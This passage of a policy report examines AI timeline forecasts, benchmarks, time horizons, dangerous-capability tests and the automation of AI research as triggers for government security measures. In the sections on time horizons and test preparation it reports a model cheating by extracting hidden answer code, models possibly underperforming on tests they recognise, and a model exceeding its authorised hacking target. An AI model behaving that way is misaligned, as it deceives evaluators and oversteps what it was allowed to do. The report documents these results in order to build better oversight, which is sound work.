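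Todd scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. In the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of the five well-known predictions settled by September 2026 came true. The failures included predictions for 2025 by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. These results are compatible with Todd's because the ledger counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. Both samples are small, and the graders chose which forecasts to include.

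Forecasters predicted AI's economic effects more accurately. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. Their errors were therefore more about what AI can do than about how fast it changes society.

It isn't clear whether the same errors will continue. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports two views among specialists. Some attribute the misses to a single piece of bad luck, because AI's abilities rise together and anyone who underestimates one will underestimate the rest. Others suspect the method, because good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. That may work badly in a field where steadily growing computing power keeps producing new abilities. Moving every date earlier by a fixed number of years would be guesswork, but the record is a reason to give the early part of the panel's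 range more weight than the panel does.

### Why a date makes a poor trigger

Suppose a government had promised to review its plans once AI researchers gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in less than 20 years. In AI Impacts' December 2024 round, answers to the question about tasks would have triggered the review, because they put the 50 percent date at 2042, 18 years away. Answers to the question about occupations would have missed the threshold by more than 50 years. Sarma and colleagues find that how a question is asked can move the answer by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

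Each respondent to these surveys supplies three pairs of a year and a probability rather than a single date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. Even experienced survey designers can also misinterpret their own questions. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of a question that asked panelists to predict the panel's own later judgment, after a reader pointed out that this was different from asking how likely the outcome was. The panel's AGI question has a similar form, so strictly speaking 2050 is a forecast of when experts will agree that AGI has arrived.

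Sarma and colleagues also describe a "moving horizon" bias: forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, although the finding comes from limited data. The dates from the 2023 survey (24 years away), the 2024 survey (18) and the panel (24) all fall within that range. This doesn't prove that the respondents were following a habit, and the date in AI Impacts' 2016 survey was 45 years away. But the pattern means that a trigger set at a forecast of ten years might not be met until AGI was obvious.

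Forecasts on platforms have the opposite problem, because they move quickly and without a stated reason. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), the Metaculus question behind the November 2030 date, had a median of June 2033 in late October 2025, which moved more than two and a half years earlier within about eight months. An agency that had chosen a median before 2032 as its trigger would have had to start its review without knowing which development had moved the forecasters, or which of its plans that development affected.

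Individual forecasters also change their dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 by the end of that year. His group, the AI Futures Project, reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had become only slightly earlier. In November 2026 it brought them forward again, after METR reported on the pace of development inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction but complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. If he is right, forecasts lag behind the evidence until a trusted source confirms it. A trigger tied to forecasts would add that lag to the lead time.

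Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at AI companies. Company researchers have better information but also stronger incentives, and there is no record of resolved cases to show how to weigh one against the other. In a tournament cited by Sarma and colleagues, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate.

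Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Moore's Law, for instance, began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving and became a schedule that chip companies felt they had to meet. Making a forecast an official trigger would also give anyone who wanted to bring on or prevent the government's response a reason to influence the forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that wealthy participants could move prediction markets on questions about the distant future, where few people trade.

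### The signals that RAND trusts most

Sarma and colleagues grade six signals by how consistent and independent they are. A high grade doesn't mean the signal predicts a particular year.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | AI needs it to progress, but it doesn't guarantee new abilities |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be irrational, as in a bubble |
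| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions differ, and participants are not a representative sample |
| Scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power and data | Medium | They may fail if designs or training methods change |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | There is no track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a lot |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

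The third grade looks generous. Sarma and colleagues concede elsewhere that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same errors. Surveys, platforms and models also respond to the same product releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements. The first grade is easier to defend because computing power is a physical quantity. But the amount of computing power does not show whether a model can design a pathogen or run a research project, so a trigger based on it alone would start a review without identifying the danger.

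### A pilot that asked what would change people's minds

A planner can ask which future observation would change a forecaster's mind, instead of asking when AGI will come. In a pilot published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, and how their estimates would change if AI systems achieved certain test results.

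METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

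Such a threefold acceleration would cube the annual growth factor, not triple it. If effective compute grew by a factor *g* each year, it grew by *g*^6 over the six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow by *g*^3 a year. If *g* were 10, for illustration, growth would have to rise from tenfold to a thousandfold a year.

The experts gave this a median probability of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. Both groups then considered a hypothetical result in which AI systems outperformed human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. On that assumption, the experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 2.5.

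Success at shorter tasks would have told them little. RE-Bench is a set of research engineering tasks that take a person about a day. Both groups agreed that AI scores above human level on it would not be very informative, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. The reason is a rule of probability:

P(acceleration) = P(result) × P(acceleration, given the result) + P(no result) × P(acceleration, given no result)

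If a forecaster is almost certain that a result will come, the second term is close to zero, so her probability given the result can hardly differ from her current one, and only a failure would surprise her. A single forecaster who held the superforecasters' two medians could give the month-long result at most a 44 percent chance (0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44), so she would learn something whether or not it came. The medians of a group need not obey the rule exactly, but it explains why an expected milestone is a weak trigger for reassessment.

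A useful trigger is therefore an observation that would lead people who now disagree to make the same decision. Suppose a safeguard cost $6 billion and would avoid $50 billion in losses if the acceleration happened. It would be worth buying if the probability of acceleration were above 12 percent. The experts would buy it today and the superforecasters would not, but both groups would buy it after the month-long result. Officials can therefore agree on the response now, while they still disagree about the odds.

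The example assumes that the two groups agree about the losses, but they disagreed in the pilot. METR also asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5 percent for every event, while the experts' were above 18 percent. A gap remained even when the forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The experts mostly took acceleration to imply AGI, but many superforecasters did not, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst. The month-long result would settle most of the argument about whether AI research will speed up, but much less of the one about how drastically to respond.

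Replacing one or two of the eight experts could noticeably change a median, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR states that the group does not represent the field. Some participants also seem to have understood "acceleration" differently from its definition. METR calls the results suggestive and wants to explore the disagreement further before running a larger survey. However, the figures are already reaching policymakers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites them as evidence that experts disagree about automated research.

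The pilot gives some support to RAND's first sample trigger, the completion of multiweek software projects, because the sceptics changed their views in response to long projects but not day-long tasks. But the worked example in the previous section also placed the danger at month-long projects, so the evidence that persuades the most people may arrive too late to build anything. An agency could start inexpensive preparations at an earlier indicator, which need not persuade everybody, and save the month-long result for expensive measures that need broad support. A larger pilot could look for such an indicator by asking participants which earlier results would make success at month-long projects more likely.

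### What forecasts are good for

Forecasts can help planners choose which futures to prepare for. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) reviewed surveys, platforms and models and concluded that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. That range was enough for it to recommend that Europe prepare. It also quotes European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who told a budget conference in 2025 that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning around 2050 and that "now we expect this to happen already next year". None of the large surveys had a median near 2026, so a budget based on her date would depend on the most optimistic company leaders being right.

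A planner using robust decision making could instead test a plan against early, middle and late dates from the published ranges, such as 2028, 2036 and 2050. Mowshowitz judges plans against both early and late dates. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has a substantial chance of arriving in 2027, so he considers a plan that needs more time than that a bad one. He thinks the same of a plan that would fail if the decisive events came later.

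Forecasts can also help compare policies. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening is little help to a minister deciding what to do, because the figure doesn't show whether any available action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how AI's progress would differ under another investment plan or a diplomatic agreement.

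The answers can be mistaken for claims about cause. Suppose forecasters consider an AI disaster more likely in a world where governments have introduced strict licensing. Licensing might increase the risk, or governments might introduce it only after alarming incidents, in which case the incidents explain both the licensing and the higher risk. Astral Codex Ten describes a way to separate these explanations by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, then comparing cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast.

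AI systems could answer large numbers of conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the competition used ordinary questions whose answers were known within months. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. The institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and compare the results. Governments cannot rerun a policy this way, so for now conditional forecasts are more useful for finding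 policies worth examining than for estimating their effects.

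## Tests of what AI systems can do, and the security measures they should prompt

Tests measure AI systems that already exist, so officials can act on a result without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. But a test can stop being informative within months, and the same model can get very different scores depending on how testers set it up.

### Benchmarks and how quickly they expire

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. Software can usually mark the answers, so testers can compare many models cheaply. Sarma and colleagues describe how benchmarks become less useful as models improve. When MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent and human experts about 90 percent. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test hardly distinguishes between them.

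Newer tests have become outdated faster. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 follows an unfamiliar rule that the solver has to infer from a few examples, so memorised answers should be of little use. Its creators reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. An early-2026 RAND report gives February scores of roughly 85 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table of indicators in another chapter of that report was already out of date, since it still placed leading models "well below expert level" on this test. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

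The same entry in RAND's table mentions FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent a few months later. In March 2026, ARC Prize released a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts the solver in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all of them.

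| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43% (2020) | 86% (2023) | 3 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 96% (November 2026) | 18 months |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | Below 10% (early 2026) | 88% (June 2026) | About 5 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Below 1% (March 2026) | 70% (November 2026) | 8 months |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. When an earlier Astra model scored 99.9 percent, the software company MindStudio explained that the difference arises because the adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as products like ChatGPT normally do. Older models ran without this feature, so comparing them with Astra's higher score is unfair. But the higher score is more relevant for a security trigger, because an attacker would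 use the best setup available.

Scores can also be too high. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

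In the earlier worked example, a safeguard took 17 months to prepare. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to 70 percent in less than half that time. A plan that names a benchmark therefore also has to include the test that will replace it. RAND recommends funding a permanent testing service that keeps writing new problems and withholds some from developers.

### Time horizons and their error bars

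METR's time horizon expresses difficulty in human working time, so it has no maximum score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the rest.
2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task.
3. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that cheated.
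4. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the lengths at which it is 50 and 80 percent.

In a simple form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which (*t*/*h*)^*β* equals 1/4.

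Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these values from METR's data file in October 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
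| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR now estimates a doubling time of 129 days for the period since 2023, with a range of 104 to 158 days. If the horizon doubles every four months, an agency with a 17-month lead time would have had to start when the horizon reached 8 hours. The whole interval for Mythos Preview lies above 8 hours, so the agency should have started by April 2026 at the latest. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the trigger is 30 hours. That falls within the interval, so it is unclear whether the model had reached it.

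The intervals are wide because there are few long tasks. According to METR (2026), the current suite contains 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When Metavert read the file, METR had published no horizon it considered robust for any model newer than Mythos Preview.

Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts cheating attempts as failures, Sol's horizon is about 11 hours. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these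 estimates robust. Whether Sol met a 30-hour trigger would depend on the scoring rule, so the trigger has to specify the rule. A security agency would also want a separate count of cheating attempts, because finding and exploiting a weakness in a test environment is a kind of hacking.

Time horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR (2026) estimates that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. METR rejects the interpretation of its time-horizon graph as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and the people it times know as little about the project as a new hire would. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people on social media share the graph with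 that interpretation.

### Work that people grade by hand

The research group Epoch AI tried to make its testing of AI models closer to real jobs by giving them its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standard they apply to each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October with an average score of 65 percent.

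Newer models did no better at reaching the full standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met it on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. On a data centre analysis, two Claude models did reach the level Epoch would expect of a contractor. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index.

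This trial was small, involved one unusual employer, and had a strict pass mark. A model that does 82 percent of a job well may save its user most of the work and still fail. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in a few weeks. The result is good evidence that these models could not yet replace Epoch's staff, but only weak evidence that this will remain true for long.

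Larger trials show the same combination of low scores and fast growth. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI's work with a paid professional's on freelance projects in fields such as architecture and animation. They judged the AI's work at least as good in 2.5 percent of projects when the test first appeared, and in 15.8 percent for Fable 5. The best model on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9 percent of the test's long professional tasks, which have checkable results.

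Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade. This makes them too optimistic about whether AI can do most people's jobs. They are less misleading about security, because many dangerous tasks are also easy to grade. For example, a program meant to break into a server either works or doesn't, and an AI system can keep trying until it does.

### Whether AI has met RAND's first trigger

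RAND's first sample trigger is the autonomous completion of multiweek software projects. The most direct evidence on it comes from MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI built with METR. The AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet, but it can run the original, read the documentation and study sample tests. To pass, its program has to produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the roughly one third that the AI never sees.

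Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is strictly a failure. The programs are open source, so the models may have seen the original code in training. Memorisation is probably not the main explanation, because AI rebuilt several programs that it showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that it had.

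Whether this meets the trigger depends on the wording:

| Possible wording | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI has completed some project that would take a person weeks, from an exact specification | Met, if one failed test in 2,001 is acceptable | gotree |
| AI has worked alone on one project for over two weeks | Met as to the work, but not shown for completion | One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600 |
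| AI completes at least half of such well-specified projects | Unclear | Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode, but that includes smaller programs |
| AI completes at least four in five | Not shown | The longest robust 80% horizon is about 3 hours |
| AI completes ordinary projects to the standard of a good senior engineer | Not met | The best models manage this on 34.7% of tasks in Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-bench |

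The 56 percent in the third row comes from The Decoder, and the last row comes from Snorkel AI, whose test judges both correctness and taste. METR's curve gives a rough check on the middle rows. For Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8. If the curve held for much longer tasks, the model would complete about 23 percent of two-week projects and 14 percent of month-long ones. These estimates go far beyond what METR can measure, and newer models are probably better.

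RAND's trigger sets no success rate or standard of quality, so the first wording is closest to it. In April 2026, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) already described the results as evidence that AI could do some weeks-long coding tasks. An agency that had adopted the trigger as written should have started its review then. The review might have left most plans unchanged, but it would have required few resources.

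The agency could write a second, stricter trigger for more expensive measures. For example, it could require AI to complete half of a secret set of projects that had each taken timed professionals at least 80 hours, with outside engineers accepting the results. The first trigger is suited to security planning, while the second is more informative about jobs.

### Tests for dangerous skills

General ability does not show whether a model can help someone build a weapon, so developers and outside testers also look for particular skills. The easiest tests to run are questions about, say, chemical or biological weapons. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) explains that a model is very unlikely to be able to guide an amateur through making a weapon if it can't answer such questions. A good score proves little, though, because making a weapon takes much more than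 answering questions.

Once models pass the easy tests, testers need harder ones. Karnofsky proposes defining in advance a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice. For biology, the model might guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to cause a catastrophe in the real world, but testers would have no practical way left to show this. Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

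A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers really tried to find the model's limit. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, warned that companies' reports can slip into describing an exploration of a model's abilities rather than an upper bound on them. To set an upper bound, testers have to keep making the tasks harder until the model fails. That was already becoming difficult in early 2025, when models did about as well on the day-long RE-Bench tasks as people did in their first two hours. Testing later models is also harder because a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

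An uplift trial measures what an AI system adds to a person's abilities. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, give one group the internet and the other the internet plus an AI model, and compare how many in each complete a task. The comparison shows whether the model helps an untrained person more than a web search would, a question that Painter says companies often raise. It also captures problems that question-and-answer tests miss, such as a user misunderstanding correct advice or spilling a sample.

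Such trials have to be large to be informative. Suppose two of 20 volunteers succeed without AI, and five of another 20 succeed with it. AI seems to have more than doubled the success rate, but if it made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 40 percent of the time. A trial this small would not justify either raising the alarm or calling the model safe. Recruiting hundreds of people takes time, and a stronger model may be on sale by the end. Sarma and colleagues note that most studies of AI's effect on productivity are also outdated in this way. In a METR trial, for example, experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI tools from early 2025.

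A plan could therefore start with the cheapest tests. When a model passes the question tests, the developer funds an uplift trial and tightens security while it runs. If a much stronger model appears before the trial is finished, the developer keeps the tighter security in place.

### Why security measures follow demonstrated capability

RAND argues that a model with dangerous abilities is a risk as soon as it exists, partly because it can be stolen. Anyone who copies its weights, the large file of numbers that makes up the model, can train away its refusals. The developer therefore needs strong security while the model is still an internal project. Painter adds that requiring this security only for models with dangerous abilities has a political advantage. People who think such abilities are far off have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will not require anything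 of anyone.

The main objection is Narayanan and Kapoor's point that passing a test is not the same as causing harm. Laboratory skills, materials, money and the risk of arrest all stand between a would-be attacker and a weapon, and defenders use AI too. What matters is roughly

added harm = extra successful attacks × harm per attack − harm that defenders avert with the same AI

A capability test is mainly relevant to the number of attacks. Karnofsky illustrates the last term with fraud. A model that was very good at fraud might do little lasting damage, because early losses would lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI.

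Karnofsky bases his thresholds on abilities that, even after defenders' likely countermeasures, carry a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion in damage or a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion. He leaves out dangers that developers could reduce quickly and cheaply, because they should simply do so. The remaining abilities include helping amateurs make biological weapons, finding valuable new software flaws much faster, and automating AI research.

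The objection is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. In cybersecurity, a defender can use a model to find a flaw before an attacker does and send the fix to millions of computers. Biology has no equivalent, since a vaccine takes months to develop and produce and then has to reach people one at a time. Waiting for some evidence of practical effect is therefore reasonable before restricting a hacking tool that defenders also need, but much less reasonable before restricting help with pathogens.

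### Claude Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, provided a practical test of the argument about defenders. An early version roughly doubled the best 80 percent time horizon on METR's list. METR's tasks include some cybersecurity, but the clearest sign of a jump in hacking ability came from outside the laboratory, in a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Mythos appeared. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported the spike in July and interpreted it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale.

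Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which, according to CodingFleet, runs on the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5. In about 5 percent of sessions, filters pass questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. The public thus got most of the model's abilities after two months, while access to the dangerous ones stayed limited.

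Such a head start lasts only until others can build something similar. The main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best of them scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had a comparable model by October or November 2026. But the gap is an average across tests, so an open model could match Mythos's score and still miss flaws that Mythos would find.

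Defenders used at least some of the time to find and report flaws, but a reported flaw remains dangerous until users install a fix. Suppose defenders find 80 percent of the flaws that a model could find, software makers fix 90 percent of those, and users install 70 percent of the fixes. That would remove only about half of the dangerous flaws (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look on machines that lack it. Better AI helps most with finding flaws, while old hospital equipment and understaffed IT departments slow the installation of fixes. The rise in disclosures is therefore good evidence that AI gave defenders a powerful tool, but we can't tell from it whether they gained more than attackers did.

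The case also shows a limit of RAND's rule. If a government waits until someone demonstrates a capability, and attackers catch up six or seven months later, only measures that take less time than that will be ready. Work on a safeguard that takes 17 months would have to start ten or eleven months before the demonstration, in response to an earlier sign such as a model that reliably finds simple flaws. The demonstration itself would remain the trigger for emergency patching and tighter access.

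### What has to be ready beforehand

Testers need access before release, including to a version of the model without safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model knows. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent when Vals AI, a testing company, counted refusals as failures. The lower figure describes what an ordinary user gets, while the higher one is closer to what someone who stole the model would get. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning.

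The terms of access also matter. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A government that wants to base decisions on such results needs an agreement or law that settles in advance which versions testers see, how early they see them, and who may publish a warning.

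Independent testers are scarce. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and sometimes skips important models because it lacks capacity. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and supports public bodies in Britain and the European Union. The title of one of its recent publications describes research abilities as "getting harder to measure". Long tasks take time to design, so a government has to pay for the next set of tests while the current one still works.

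The tests can be dangerous. After a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Anyone testing a model's hacking skills therefore needs to run it on computers isolated from real systems. METR also looks for providers that keep no data from its private tasks, because leaked tasks could end up in a model's training data.

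Developers also have to protect the model's weights from theft. Many safety frameworks use a RAND scale whose third level means security strong enough to deter criminal hackers. Higher levels are meant to protect against states, and experts disagree about whether a company can do that for long. Painter reports that a company with fewer than 30 employees can reach the frontier of AI development. One person told him that such a company might have to stop all its research and put everyone to work on security.

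## Measurements of how far AI research is automated

AI research automation, the use of AI to develop better AI, can make any trigger based on AI's abilities come too late because it shortens the time horizon's doubling time. In the earlier example, an agency that needed 17 months for a safeguard had to start at a time horizon of about 30 hours if the horizon doubled every seven months. If progress became twice as fast, the horizon would rise from 30 hours to the danger level of 160 hours in eight and a half months, half the time the agency needs. To finish in time, the agency would have to start at 5.5 hours. Sarma and colleagues therefore consider AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

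The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, described two dangers of automating AI research in an August 2026 report. Risks could arrive sooner, leaving less time to build defences. People would also check less of what the models do, so a model with harmful tendencies might build its successor. AI developers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the extreme case, in which AI builds better AI with no human involvement.

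### Tasks, output and pace

Companies publish figures on how much of the work AI does, how much more each researcher produces, and how fast the resulting models improve. One of these figures can be large while another is small.

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks. Five are quick, such as writing code and launching experiments, and take half a week each. The other five, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results, take a week and a half each, so the project takes ten weeks. If AI does the five quick tasks instantly, half the tasks are automated, but the project still takes seven and a half weeks, so the pace rises by a third. If someone has to spend half a week checking the AI's work, the pace rises by only a quarter.

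The general rule, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original working time that AI affects and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI affects half the time, the pace can at most double, however fast the AI is. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least 90 percent of the original time.

The rule assumes that researchers cannot skip the slow tasks, but sometimes they can, for instance by running many crude experiments instead of one carefully chosen one. A reader made a related point about a post by Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to infer researchers' gains from the amount of code they produce. If other work takes half the time and nobody can skip it, even instant coding should at most double the amount of useful code. A company whose code output has grown much more than that either has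 found a way to avoid some of the other work or is writing a lot of code that contributes little.

### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often the company's agents finish a task without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

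Success depends heavily on the kind of work. A Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives these figures from OpenAI:

| Kind of task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

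These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed over the year, which could account for part of the improvement. For example, if half of the delegated tasks involved monitoring and half involved serving code, agents would succeed at 52 percent of them. If three quarters involved monitoring and one quarter involved serving code, the same model would succeed at 65.5 percent. The change in tasks could also make the improvement look smaller than it was, because OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before.

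The writer Ramez Naam considers such workplace data better evidence than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that the tasks OpenAI's agents can reliably complete lengthened much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's time horizons would imply. The agents' success rates were also lower. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded half the time at tasks of about 17 hours on METR's tests, but six months later OpenAI's agents still succeeded less than half the time at real work that takes two to four hours. Some of that gap is probably because METR times people who are new to a project and therefore slow. But Naam is right that an agency shouldn't treat a benchmark time horizon as the length of task a laboratory can delegate to AI.

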